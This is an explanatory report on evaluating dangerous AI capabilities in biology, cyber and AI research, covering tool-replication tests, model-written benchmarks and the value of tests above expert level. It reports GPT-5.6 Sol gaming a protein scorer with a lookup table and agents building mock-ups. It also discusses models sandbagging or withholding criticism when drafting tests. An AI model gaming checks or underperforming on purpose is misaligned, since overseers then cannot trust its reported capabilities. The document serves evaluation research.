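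The agent gets the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the paper's abstract or the full paper. It can use the internet only to install software packages. A separate machine then runs the agent's copy of the original tool on a task the agent couldn't see. The score, called reproduction fidelity, is the copy's result as a percentage of the original's result on the same measure.

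Muthupandiyan and colleagues chose three tools of increasing complexity. One is a closed-source molecule design program, which they don't name for commercial reasons. ProteinMPNN takes the shape of a protein's backbone and proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures, but the test covers only its simplest function.

| Tool | Measure | Original tool's result | Highest possible fidelity | Best genuine attempt with the full paper | Original code on the same budget |
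|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule designer | Share of outputs that are valid molecules | 97.5% | 102.6% | 101.4% | Code not public |
| ProteinMPNN | Share of amino acids that match the natural protein | 50.9% | 196.5% | 112.5% | 89% |
| RFdiffusion3 | Share of structures that a sequence could fold into | 95% | 105.3% | 60.0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 got all three of the best scores. The attempts cost only about $21 each on average for computing and model use. By comparison, dozens of academics worked on retraining AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, from scratch.

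However, Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the training data, which someone copying a withheld tool might have to collect themselves. They suggest that controlling access to data may do more to prevent misuse than withholding code. The larger tools would also need much more computing power.

### How a copy can score above 100%

A fidelity above 100% means the copy beat the original on one measure. For ProteinMPNN, a fidelity of 112.5% means the copy matched about 57% of the natural amino acids, compared with 51% for the original. The agent's only goal was to raise this number, while the original developers were building a tool for many uses. ProteinMPNN also dates from 2022, so the agent may have used newer methods.

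Many different sequences can fold into the same shape, so matching the natural protein more closely doesn't necessarily mean designing better proteins. The score also depends on the baseline. The ProteinMPNN paper reports 52.4%, and against that figure the best copy's fidelity would be about 109%.

A fairer comparison is with the original code, which reached 89% of ProteinMPNN's published performance on the same 12-hour budget, so Claude Opus 5 made better use of the time. This is impressive engineering, but it doesn't show that the agent is better than the people who built ProteinMPNN, because nobody asked them to redesign it for a 12-hour run.

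SecureBio tested a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards off and reports fidelities from 77.9% to 106.6% across the tasks. If SecureBio used the same tools and baselines, the 106.6% must be for ProteinMPNN, because the maximums for the other two are lower. That score would mean matching about 54% of the amino acids, which is less than Claude Opus 5's best attempt. If the 77.9% is for RFdiffusion3, on which three of the four earlier agents did worst, about 74 of every 100 structures passed, compared with 57 in the best earlier genuine attempt.

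The low maximum scores show that replication has a ceiling. On the molecule designer task, all four agents averaged between 99.2% and 101.6%, so the task is saturated and can't distinguish between them.

### High scores from lookup tables and simple shapes

The RFdiffusion3 results show how an agent can get a high score on held-out tests without doing the project. To grade a structure, the scorer designs a sequence for it, predicts how that sequence would fold, and checks whether the two shapes match. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 89.5% and 105.3%, where 105.3% is the highest possible fidelity. But in all six attempts it built a lookup table of known proteins instead of training a model. Between 86% and 98% of its structures were near-identical to natural ones, which pass the check easily because they already fold.

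In Claude Opus 5's better attempts, almost none of the protein structures included flat sheets. Natural proteins contain both sheets and helices, and 98 of the original tool's 100 structures included sheets. Helices may be easier to fold reliably, so Claude's 60% probably overstates how much of the original tool it had rebuilt. Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't count any attempt on RFdiffusion3 as a clear success.

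They noticed both problems because they also measured how closely the structures resembled known proteins and which shapes the structures contained. Adding such measures to the score would help, but an agent could then optimize for those too. Testers could keep some of the measures secret, or require that the copy be a trained model of the right kind.

Failing scores are also hard to interpret, because RFdiffusion3's original code scored zero. The published recipe needs far more than the 12 hours on one processor that the test allows, so an agent that follows the paper will fail. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored zero in all six attempts, but that doesn't show it would fail with a realistic amount of computing time. Testers know that a published result is achievable, but they still have to check that it is achievable within the limits they set.

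### When the paper is in the training data

An agent may remember a published tool instead of working out how to build it. To check for this, Muthupandiyan and colleagues had a model read the records of all 72 attempts and flag signs that the agent was recalling details it hadn't been given. The model found clear signs in seven attempts and suggestive ones in 17 more. ProteinMPNN, the older of the two open-source tools, accounted for 17 of these 24 attempts. They also measured how much of each agent's code exactly matched the original. The highest average was 6.3%, for Claude Opus 5 when it had only the abstract of the ProteinMPNN paper.

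Memory probably helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the performance. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82.1% when it worked from the ProteinMPNN abstract, though it showed no sign of recall and none of its code matched. Qwen3.8-2.4T, another open-weight model, showed suggestive signs of recall in five of its six ProteinMPNN attempts and had the lowest scores. Neither check would catch an agent that remembered an idea and wrote new code for it, so some of Sol's 82.1% could come from memory.

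If an agent's score depends on what it remembers about a tool, the score overstates the danger for tools whose code is secret. Only one of the three tools, the molecule designer, is closed-source, and it is also the simplest. A more informative test would use a complex tool that the agent can't have read about. Test builders could perhaps borrow one from a developer before publication, much as OpenAI borrowed unpublished results for Bio-Probe.

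Access to the full paper raised average fidelity on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% and made no clear difference on the other tools. Publishing only an abstract may therefore give a developer little protection, at least for a simple tool in a field the agent already knows well.

### New methods in computational biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes open-ended projects, which have no published result to copy. One is EUREKA-Bench, the proxy task in which a model invents new prediction methods in computational biology. According to the description Turner quotes, the tasks cover enzyme function, molecular properties, protein stability, gene regulation, and the interactions between bacteria and the viruses that infect them. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has thought to test for.

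OpenAI scores each method's accuracy on held-out results and grades its novelty separately. This is a sensible design, because a method can be accurate or new without being both. But a method can also do well on both scores for unrelated reasons. For example, an agent could take a well-known model and add an original component that contributes nothing. The method would then be accurate because of the model and look new only because of the useless component.

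Testers can check whether a new idea was responsible for the result by removing the new component and measuring accuracy again. If accuracy doesn't fall, the idea wasn't responsible. This takes one more run per component and doesn't require anyone to judge how creative the idea is.

A harder objection is that graders can't recognize novelty. No specialist has read everything, and a grader may mistake an unfamiliar method for a new one or dismiss a new one because it resembles something old. Testers could measure how often this happens by giving graders an undated mix of old methods from obscure papers and recent methods that were new when they appeared. If graders can't tell the two apart, their novelty scores for the agent don't mean much.

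OpenAI describes EUREKA-Bench as exploratory. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made small net progress over GPT-6 Astra across OpenAI's tests for the Critical biology threshold. Mowshowitz doubts that the newer model has reached Critical but is not confident.

### A laboratory project in simulation

The Critical threshold also covers a model that completes a whole biological engineering cycle by itself, and a project from Sequitur Research comes closer to testing this. In simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. The same work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and nobody could steer it once the run started.

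OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a concerning result. Setting a good one would be hard, since a model might complete 90% of the workflow and fail at a step that any technician could do for it. The share of steps completed would then understate the danger from a model working with a person.

The main reason to simulate experiments is that real ones need too much expertise, time and equipment. *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab* makes this argument for SciGym, a test in which models run experiments on simulated biological systems. A simulation can also run many times from exactly the same starting point.

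A simulator includes only the failures its programmers thought of. In a real laboratory, samples get contaminated and machines jam. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes everyday laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that automated laboratories running around the clock still need repairs.

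For this reason, success in simulation is weak evidence that a model could finish the real project. Failure is more informative, because Sequitur's simulation assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, and a model that can't finish the work there probably couldn't finish it in a worse one. This only holds if the simulator is accurate, since a capable model could fail if the simulator rejects an unusual procedure that would work in reality.

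Testers can run part of a project in the laboratory when the biology is harmless. In one project, OpenAI ran several rounds of experiments on a benign system with GPT-5, and the model introduced a new mechanism that made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times more efficient. The efficiency gain is a physical measurement with no obvious maximum. However, the project was narrow, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can manage a whole laboratory.

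### AI research as the project

Developers also use projects to test whether models can speed up AI research. OpenAI worries that such a speedup could increase AI capabilities faster than anyone can develop safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would.

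The tests for GPT-5.2-Codex included both replication and open-ended projects. PaperBench-10 is a replication test, while MLE-bench-30 is open-ended because the agent enters 30 past machine-learning competitions and can in principle beat every human entry. Of the other two tests, one used code changes that OpenAI employees had made, and the other used problems that had delayed OpenAI's research.

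In November 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold, the first of its publicly released models to do so. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) seems to conflict with that determination. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization, and none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

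These findings are compatible, because an assistant can save researchers a great deal of time while producing work they have to correct, and because Epoch's tasks differ from OpenAI's. But Hong's result is a reason not to infer from a high benchmark score that a model can do the whole job. It also suggests that whole projects can still measure progress that many question sets can't.

### What a few long runs can show

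Long projects give few results, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran each agent only three times per tool and condition. Working from the abstract, Claude Opus 5 scored 57.9%, 1.1% and 0.0% on RFdiffusion3, and the average of 19.6% is not close to any of them. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasize the best attempt because someone trying to copy a tool could run the agent several times and keep the best result. However, the best score from three runs is a poor estimate of the best score from 50.

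Three failures rule out very little. Even Kimi K3's six zeros show only that, with 95% confidence, its success rate under those conditions is below about 39%.

Rubrics produce many grades per project, but the grades within a project depend on each other, so they make a score less precise than the same number of independent grades would. *LabBench* has about 420 criteria across its 20 tasks. If they were all independent, GPT-6 Astra's score would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The reported interval is 34% to 48%, or seven points either way, which is about what 190 independent criteria would give.

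The software around the model adds more uncertainty. In a shorter experiment on ProteinMPNN, Kimi K3 scored 71.9% with the standard agent software and zero with Claude Code, probably because it had trouble calling the tools. Scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by no more than 1.6 points when the models were run with their own developers' software instead.

Evaluators can afford more runs of projects that run entirely on computers. Showing that a model's success rate on one tool is below 5% takes 59 straight failures, which would cost about $1,800 at the average price of an RFdiffusion3 attempt. But repeated runs on one tool don't show how the model would do on others. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think a fuller study needs about ten times as many tools as theirs. At their average price per run, 59 runs on each of 30 tools would cost about $37,000 per model, and more for tools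 that need longer training. Writing 30 scorers that a lookup table can't fool would probably be harder than paying for the runs.

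## The case for tests written by the models themselves

Skilled people need a long time to write questions and scorers, and models could do much of that work. Some researchers argue that people will eventually have to let them. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which ordinary tests no longer measure progress among the best models. In that situation, at least one of four conditions holds:

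- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the leading models.
- People can't verify a proposed reference answer, so there is no answer key.
- People can't judge a whole answer.
- People can't tell a difficult question from an unclear one, so difficulty labels mean little.

Marro and colleagues don't expect proof checkers to solve the problem, since many tasks are hard to formalize and a formal statement can itself be wrong. They propose that models write the questions, answer them and look for errors in each other's answers, while people settle only small, specific disputes. A mathematician can often tell whether one step of a 50-page proof follows from the step before it, even though nobody may be able to confirm the whole proof. The method therefore suits fields where a person can confirm that an answer is wrong by checking something small, such as a failing test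 case or a counterexample to one claim.

### From a question to a verdict

Each round involves an author model and an answering model.

1. The author writes a question and its own answer. Every other model looks for faults in both, and a single upheld objection eliminates the question. An author therefore can't win by asking something impossible.
2. The answering model submits an answer or gives up. If it gives up, the author wins.
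3. The author accepts the answer or makes a specific objection with evidence. It can object that the answer contains an error, or that the answer leaves out so much that nobody could check it in the time available.
4. The two models debate the objection for up to five turns each, and the remaining models vote on it. A unanimous vote stands. Otherwise people decide, looking only at the disputed claim, the evidence and the debate.

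An answer counts as correct unless a critic points out an error and the adjudicators agree. Marro and colleagues call such an answer "critique-resilient" and acknowledge that the verdict depends on who the critics are and how much time the adjudicators have.

### Estimating difficulty from wins and losses

Nobody labels the questions by difficulty. Marro and colleagues infer it from the results, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors by who beats whom. Chess ratings work in a similar way. The chance that the answering model wins is

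P(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ)

Here β is the answering model's strength. The author's strength, α, combines its skill at writing hard questions with its skill at catching errors. The last term, δ, is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts the result into a probability, which is 50% when t is zero and rises towards 100% as t grows.

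Suppose β is 1, α is 0.5 and δ is 0.5. The sum is zero, so the answering model wins half the time. If the same author writes an easier question, with a δ of −0.5, the sum is 1 and the answering model wins about 73% of the time. In practice, testers work backwards from the recorded wins and losses to find the values of β, α and δ that best fit them.

Only the differences between these values affect the prediction, so adding 1 to every β and every α does not change it. Marro and colleagues fix the scale by setting the average β to zero. If every model improved by the same amount, their estimated strengths would stay the same and the questions would look easier. To apply the method to a capability threshold, testers would have to keep some old models and old questions in every round as reference points.

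### Eight models in mathematics

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields of mathematics, 352 in total, and every other model tried to answer it. The four strongest models produced a valid question in every field within five attempts, while GPT-3.5 did so in only eight fields. This left 1,897 valid rounds, of which the answering model won 1,226. The project cost about $3,300 in model use and took 90 hours of human labour.

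When Marro and colleagues fitted the scores to part of the data, the scores correctly predicted 92% of the remaining results, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common outcome. The ranking of answering models also correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order) with their rankings on three mathematics competitions from 2025.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the models fell into two groups with very different scores. Four scored above 80% on all three competitions, and the other four scored below 30%. Ranking the strong group above the weak one, and ordering the models within each group at random, would give a correlation of about 0.76 on average. So the experiment shows that the method separates strong models from weak ones, but provides little evidence that it can rank the strong ones, which a test above expert level has to do.

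Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with models as weak as GPT-3.5, and the rankings barely changed. They see this as a sign that people could judge disputes between models much more capable than people. But panels of models had settled nearly all the disputes in the main experiment, and people had ruled on only 61 claims, so replacing the people could not have changed the rankings much. The sample questions also resemble graduate exercises, which trained mathematicians can follow from start to finish.

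### Cyber tasks that models already build

Models already build cybersecurity tasks in large numbers, mostly from vulnerabilities that people discovered. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used agents to assemble cyber ranges. The agents first attacked 239 programs with known flaws and recorded what each attack required and what access it gave. They then combined compatible attacks into networks with three machines to break into, one after another.

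An agent given the attack instructions completed 1,148 of the 1,840 candidate networks (62%), and Jiang and colleagues discarded the rest. An independent audit of 150 accepted networks found that the original flaw still worked properly in 146. Setting up a network and testing it once took about 16 minutes on average, while AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. The networks are much simpler than Zero Energy, though, and contain only 287 different attack paths, each placed in four surroundings. Even so, between 24.5% and 47% of the frontier agents' runs that broke into the first machine failed to complete the rest of the path.

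Human review of another pipeline was less favourable. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents turn public vulnerability reports into tasks in which a model must repair the software. The agents reported success on 499 of 554 vulnerabilities, but human reviewers accepted only 312 of those (63%). The most common fault, in 94 cases, was that the agents had built a mock-up instead of using the real software. In 42 of these cases, the real software was unavailable. In others, the agents had decided that it was too complex to build, and the agent checking their work sometimes accepted this reason.

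Luo and colleagues improved the checking by giving a judge model a list of typical faults and telling it to ignore the builders' justifications. The judge's verdicts then matched those of human reviewers on all 500 vulnerabilities in a follow-up study. They made a 190-task test from the accepted tasks, and the best of ten models from 2025 scored 42% on it. The test measures repair rather than attack, and newer models would presumably do better.

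Both pipelines make tasks cheaper to produce, but neither produces tasks beyond human experts. The vulnerabilities are public, and the model that built each network could complete it when given instructions. A model can write harder tasks for its successors because hiding a flaw is often easier than finding one. In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) had models plant new flaws in real programs. They kept a flaw only if the altered program still passed its ordinary tests and an attack worked on the altered version but not on the original. They use the resulting 1,034 flaws, from 80 projects, to train models that repair software. A tester could use the same check to build a test, and the model that plants a flaw wouldn't need to be able to find it unaided.

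*Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) proposes training a model that plants flaws against a model that finds them, so that each improves as the other does. This is only a proposal so far, and the training could come to favor flaws that matter little in practice. According to *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), most flaw generators change a single statement, while more than 65% of real vulnerabilities require changes to several lines. For cyber ranges, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists as unsolved the similar problem of telling whether a generated network reflects current threats or is merely built correctly.

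### Errors that no critic finds

An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Software testing gives an idea of how often this happens when the checks are imperfect. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that on the software test SWE-bench Verified, stricter checks rejected 17.7% of the median leading agent's repairs that had passed the original checks.

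Marro and colleagues reply that testers can run stronger critics on the old questions later and update the scores. That helps with ranking, but a developer deciding whether to release a model has only the critics available at the time. Fortunately, missed errors make the answering model look more capable than it is, so in a dangerous capability test they are more likely to cause unnecessary caution than false reassurance.

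Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by having GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question. In 4.2% of the pairs, the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Among the four strongest models, the rate was 0.4% or lower. This is encouraging, but the comparison can't detect a mistake that both models made.

Models are likely to share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose each of seven critics has a 30% chance of missing a particular error. All seven will miss it only about 0.02% of the time if they miss errors independently, but 30% of the time if they all have the same blind spot. Using models from several developers should bring the figure closer to 0.02%, and the mathematics experiment used models from six. But in that experiment the whole pool examined only the questions and the question authors' own answers. Only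 the question's author criticized each competitor's answer, so a single model's blind spot was enough for a wrong answer to go undetected.

A shared blind spot is more dangerous when it affects which questions the models write. A model may never write a test for an ability it lacks, so a successor could have that ability without anyone noticing. In *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a safety test of five AI systems in biology, three of the five helped to draft the prompts. Having the same model write more questions may not help much. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated runs produced increasingly similar flaws, and suggests varying the prompts or combining several models.

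Testers can measure some blind spots by planting errors in correct answers and counting how many each critic finds. This is a better measure than how often a critic's verdicts are right. GPT-5.4 agreed with 95% of GPT-3.5's verdicts in the mathematics experiment, but if most of the answers were correct, a critic that accepted everything would also score well. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the share a critic finds is probably an upper limit on the share of natural errors it would find.

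### A drafting model that holds back

Models can underperform on purpose when AISI instructs them to, and writing tests would give them more ways to do it. A model could write easy questions, ignore errors it notices, or avoid the most dangerous topics.

The results alone might not reveal that a critic is deliberately withholding criticism. Marro and colleagues considered giving each model separate scores for writing questions and for criticizing answers, but abandoned the idea. When an answer survives, the recorded outcome is the same whether the question was easy, the critic missed an error, or the critic noticed an error and stayed silent. Testers could catch some cases by comparing critics, since a capable model that keeps accepting answers in which weaker models find errors would look suspicious.

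The harm depends on how this affects the successor's score. Easy questions and ignored errors raise the score, which makes the successor look more dangerous and wastes a test. Avoiding a dangerous topic is worse, because the test then reassures people about a capability it never measured. Testers can limit this by assigning the topics themselves, as Marro and colleagues did with the 44 fields of mathematics. The model writing the test could still choose a harmless part of the assigned topic, so someone who understands the threat has to review the questions.

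The answering model could also fail deliberately, which is probably the most serious problem for ruling out a capability. Each question, unlike an unsolved problem, comes with an answer from the model that wrote it, and that answer has survived criticism. Testers can therefore notice when a successor misses questions that its predecessor answered. They can't be certain that the successor held back, though, because the predecessor may have started with the answer and built the question from it. For example, a model can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, which an honest and more capable successor might fail to find.

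A mixed pool of models makes holding back harder, as long as models from different developers don't do it in the same way. But this pool is hard to assemble for hazardous tasks. Ordinary versions would refuse many of the questions, and under Marro and colleagues' rules a model that doesn't answer loses the round. Testers would need versions of every author, critic and answering model with safeguards turned off, and a developer normally has these only for its own models. A government institute that tests several developers' models might be able to collect them.

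Automatic checkers reduce the need to trust the critics. For example, Lbath and colleagues' check would expose a model that only pretended to plant a flaw. But if a model fails to find a flaw, no checker can show that it was trying.

### Hard tasks and confusing ones

Under Marro and colleagues' rules, an author's score rises when other models fail, so it can gain from questions that are confusing rather than hard. The admission stage removes some of these, but if every critic reads an ambiguous question the same way, none will object. A more careful later model might then notice a second meaning and lose the round. Testers can look for such questions by comparing strong and weak models, since a question that both fail equally often may well be faulty. This check doesn't help when every model fails, as often happens on the hardest questions.

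Clear tasks can also be difficult for the wrong reason. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) automatically rewrote the code of 16 fairly easy hacking challenges without changing the attack that solves them. Models still succeeded 96% of the time when the rewrite renamed variables and added meaningless comments, but 28% of the time when a tool scrambled the code more thoroughly. A model told to write harder cyber tasks could lower success rates the same way, by scrambling easy ones. Honarvar and colleagues say that their variants do not test new cybersecurity skills. Real attackers do sometimes face scrambled code, but a low score on such a task wouldn't show that a model is bad at finding vulnerabilities.

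A test can also overstate an agent's ability. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes 658 automatically packaged challenges that are graded only on the final answer. An agent that found a shortcut would get full credit without using the skill the challenge was supposed to measure.

Dong and colleagues question whether saturation calls for harder tasks. On a test of 40 programming contests, the ten best models tied when they were scored only on whether they beat the median human, but the same runs separated them into three groups when the score could keep rising above that level. Dong and colleagues would let models help write scoring programs but not award the scores, because model judges are too easy to fool. Their approach works only for tasks that produce a quantity, such as the speed of a program. It could distinguish an exploit that works 20% of the time from one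 that works 90% of the time, but it offers little for a task that no model completes.

### Short, checkable errors in laboratory biology

Some errors in biology, such as a wrong calculation or a missing reagent, suit this method because a biologist can usually confirm them from a few lines. *LABBench2* (2026) includes 20 types of question about genetic sequences and similar data. A biologist wrote a template for each type, and a program turned each template into 20 variants. The test also includes protocols with errors that its builders introduced, so they know what the model should find.

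In much laboratory work, a protocol with a mistake in it may still work and merely produce less material, whereas one false step invalidates a proof. A critic could therefore identify a real error, and the adjudicators could uphold the objection, even though the protocol would still help an attacker. The test would then record a failure and understate the danger. A protocol with no visible mistake can also fail in the lab.

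Many disputes in biology also concern judgement. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal et al., 2026) tested models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols. Models did relatively badly when the task depended on intuition about the best or most likely approach. Specialists may disagree about such a choice, and neither side can point to a single line that proves the other wrong. Adjudicators would have to rely on expert consensus again, which the method was meant to avoid.

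An experiment could settle the matter, but nobody should run one to check a hazardous design. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses existing laboratory measurements instead. Two computational biologists, with help from models, drafted hazardous scenarios in which a model must choose changes to a protein. They kept only scenarios with suitable data, and another expert reviewed them. The final test has 30 scenarios and 187,695 measurements.

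Across 15 models, 21.4% of the changes proposed without any tools were among the most hazardous tenth of those measured. Random choices would land there about 10% of the time, so the models clearly have some skill. With specialized biological software and several rounds of revision, the share rose only to 23.5%. Evaluators can grade these answers against the data without critics, but the data cover only single changes that someone has measured, so this method doesn't work for entirely new designs, which are the main concern of the Critical biology threshold.

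Evaluators already use models to grade longer answers about hazardous biology. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and rubrics, and an earlier OpenAI model graded the answers. OpenAI compared the grades with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubric where they differed.

Studies of harmless tasks suggest that such graders can be accurate on average. In *LabCompiler* (2026), eight biologists checked model judges on tasks that included repairing protocols. Their average scores differed from the models' by less than two percentage points, but individual errors may have cancelled out. Sivakumar and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra as the grader, although it was also one of the nine models tested. They had it grade one criterion at a time, and the highest score, 59%, went to a competitor, Claude Opus 5.

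A critic has to notice errors that nobody has listed, which is harder than applying a rubric that experts have approved. Testers could measure this skill with harmless protocols that laboratories have tried but not published, including some that failed. If the objections that adjudicators uphold don't predict which protocols failed, then surviving criticism means little in laboratory biology.

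## The case against building tests above expert level

All these approaches assume that harder tests are worth building. There are three main reasons to doubt this: a model that matches experts is already dangerous, a higher score wouldn't change any decision, and the people who write tests could do more good working on something else.

In biology, developers have worried most about novices gaining a specialist's abilities. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in June 2025 that the company was "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" than about entirely new threats (Nolan, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, 2025). If that is the main danger, a model that troubleshoots virology better than most virologists already has the abilities that cause concern, and how far it outperforms them hardly matters. Heidecke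 was describing the models of that year, though, and did not object to harder tests.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) distinguishes between showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all moved to the second kind of claim in biology. They conceded that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Once a developer has conceded this and switched the safeguards on, a higher score on the same kind of test no longer changes any decision.

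Building these tests also takes money and experts' time. Two human baselines on each of 50 32-hour tasks require 3,200 hours of expert work, or $640,000 at $200 an hour, excluding the cost of building the tasks. Those experts could instead try to break a model's safeguards or study how people use it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for more research on people and models working together in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, because a benchmark score doesn't show how much more harm a user could do with the model's help. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs.

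These critics mostly think that tests are insufficient, and none of them calls for an end to hard tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, are among the most sceptical. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that tests can prove a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. In their example, testers first found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of a set of memory flaws. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. This is a good reason to distrust a model's failures on tests of any difficulty, but it doesn't make a success on a very hard test less informative.

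### When a test result can change a decision

Whether a higher score matters depends on what the developer already believes. Suppose adding extra safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit, and leaving them out causes a loss of 20 units if the model has the dangerous capability. The developer should then add the safeguards whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above 5%.

Suppose also that a model without the capability always fails the test. If the developer starts out 60% sure the model has the capability, a failure lowers the chance below 5% only if the test catches at least 96.5% of capable models. Few tests are that reliable, so the developer will probably add the safeguards whatever the result. If the developer starts at 10%, a test that catches 53% of capable models is enough. If it starts at 2%, it would leave the safeguards out without a test, but would add them if the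 model passed one.

The critics are right that another hard test would rarely change anything for the High biology threshold, because developers already treat that capability as likely. A hard test could matter more for the Critical biology threshold. The experts OpenAI invited to try its November 2026 model thought it was weak at inventing new threats, so a clear success at that would be important news.

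A developer still has to say what it would do with the test result. In an earlier post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman complained that Google DeepMind hadn't made clear whether it thought a model was less capable than a human expert, or safe even if it was more capable.

### Testing a person and a model together

Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure is a ratio:

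U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. One suggestion is that studies should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a ratio of 5. Also testing the model alone shows whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's answer.

Dividing people's scores with a model's help by their scores without it works for measuring the threat from novices, who start with low scores. But if experts already score 40% on a set of tasks, the ratio can't exceed 2.5, even if the model helps them to a perfect score. To measure how much a model helps experts, evaluators therefore need tasks that experts rarely complete alone, which means building tests above expert level and having experts take them with the model's help.

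When nobody succeeds without the model but some people succeed with it, the ratio of assisted to unassisted success rates is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has given people a new capability. But the warning is unreliable when the sample is small. If ten people try without the model and all fail, the true unassisted success rate could still be as high as 26%.

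Such studies can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio for a new model from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier studies. This is sensible, but the method then depends on the tests it was supposed to improve on. If all the benchmarks are saturated, two models of very different ability get the same estimate.

### Assuming the capability is present

A developer can also skip the measurement and assume that a model is dangerous. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in biology. It later prepared as though every new model could reach the High threshold in cybersecurity, according to GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance*. OpenAI also expects that people may be able to misuse any company's frontier models for cyberattacks.

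The assumption is quick to make, and if it is wrong, it leads to too much caution rather than too little. But excess caution has drawbacks too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including some that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits would also keep some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities.

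Developers can probably tolerate these burdens at the High level. Assuming that every model is Critical would be much more burdensome, because the safeguards would then apply during development too. A company with competitors is unlikely to maintain them for long without evidence. The assumption also doesn't help a developer identify which of its models needs the most protection.

Most importantly, a model that might be dangerous is only as safe as its safeguards. When Stein-Perlman reviewed companies' safeguards in August 2025, the filters against misuse seemed adequate at some companies when switched on. The companies' claims about protecting their model files from theft were much weaker. For example, shortly before Anthropic had to meet its security standard, it changed the standard to no longer cover theft by insiders who could request access to the systems that handle those files.

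Experts who stop writing capability tests would have plenty of work testing safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts in OpenAI's collection of tricks to get a model to help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other filters should catch some of the rest. Heidecke said that even "one in 100,000 performance" isn't good enough for preventing help with biological weapons. If this means that fewer than one harmful request in 100,000 should get through, testers would need about 300,000 varied attempts without a failure to show this with 95% confidence.

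However, testing only the safeguards would not be enough. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should test models both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards show how much harm someone could do by stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards, and so how strong the safeguards have to be.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic relied on its employees' judgement when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic surveyed 16 staff members on whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

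METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined this survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

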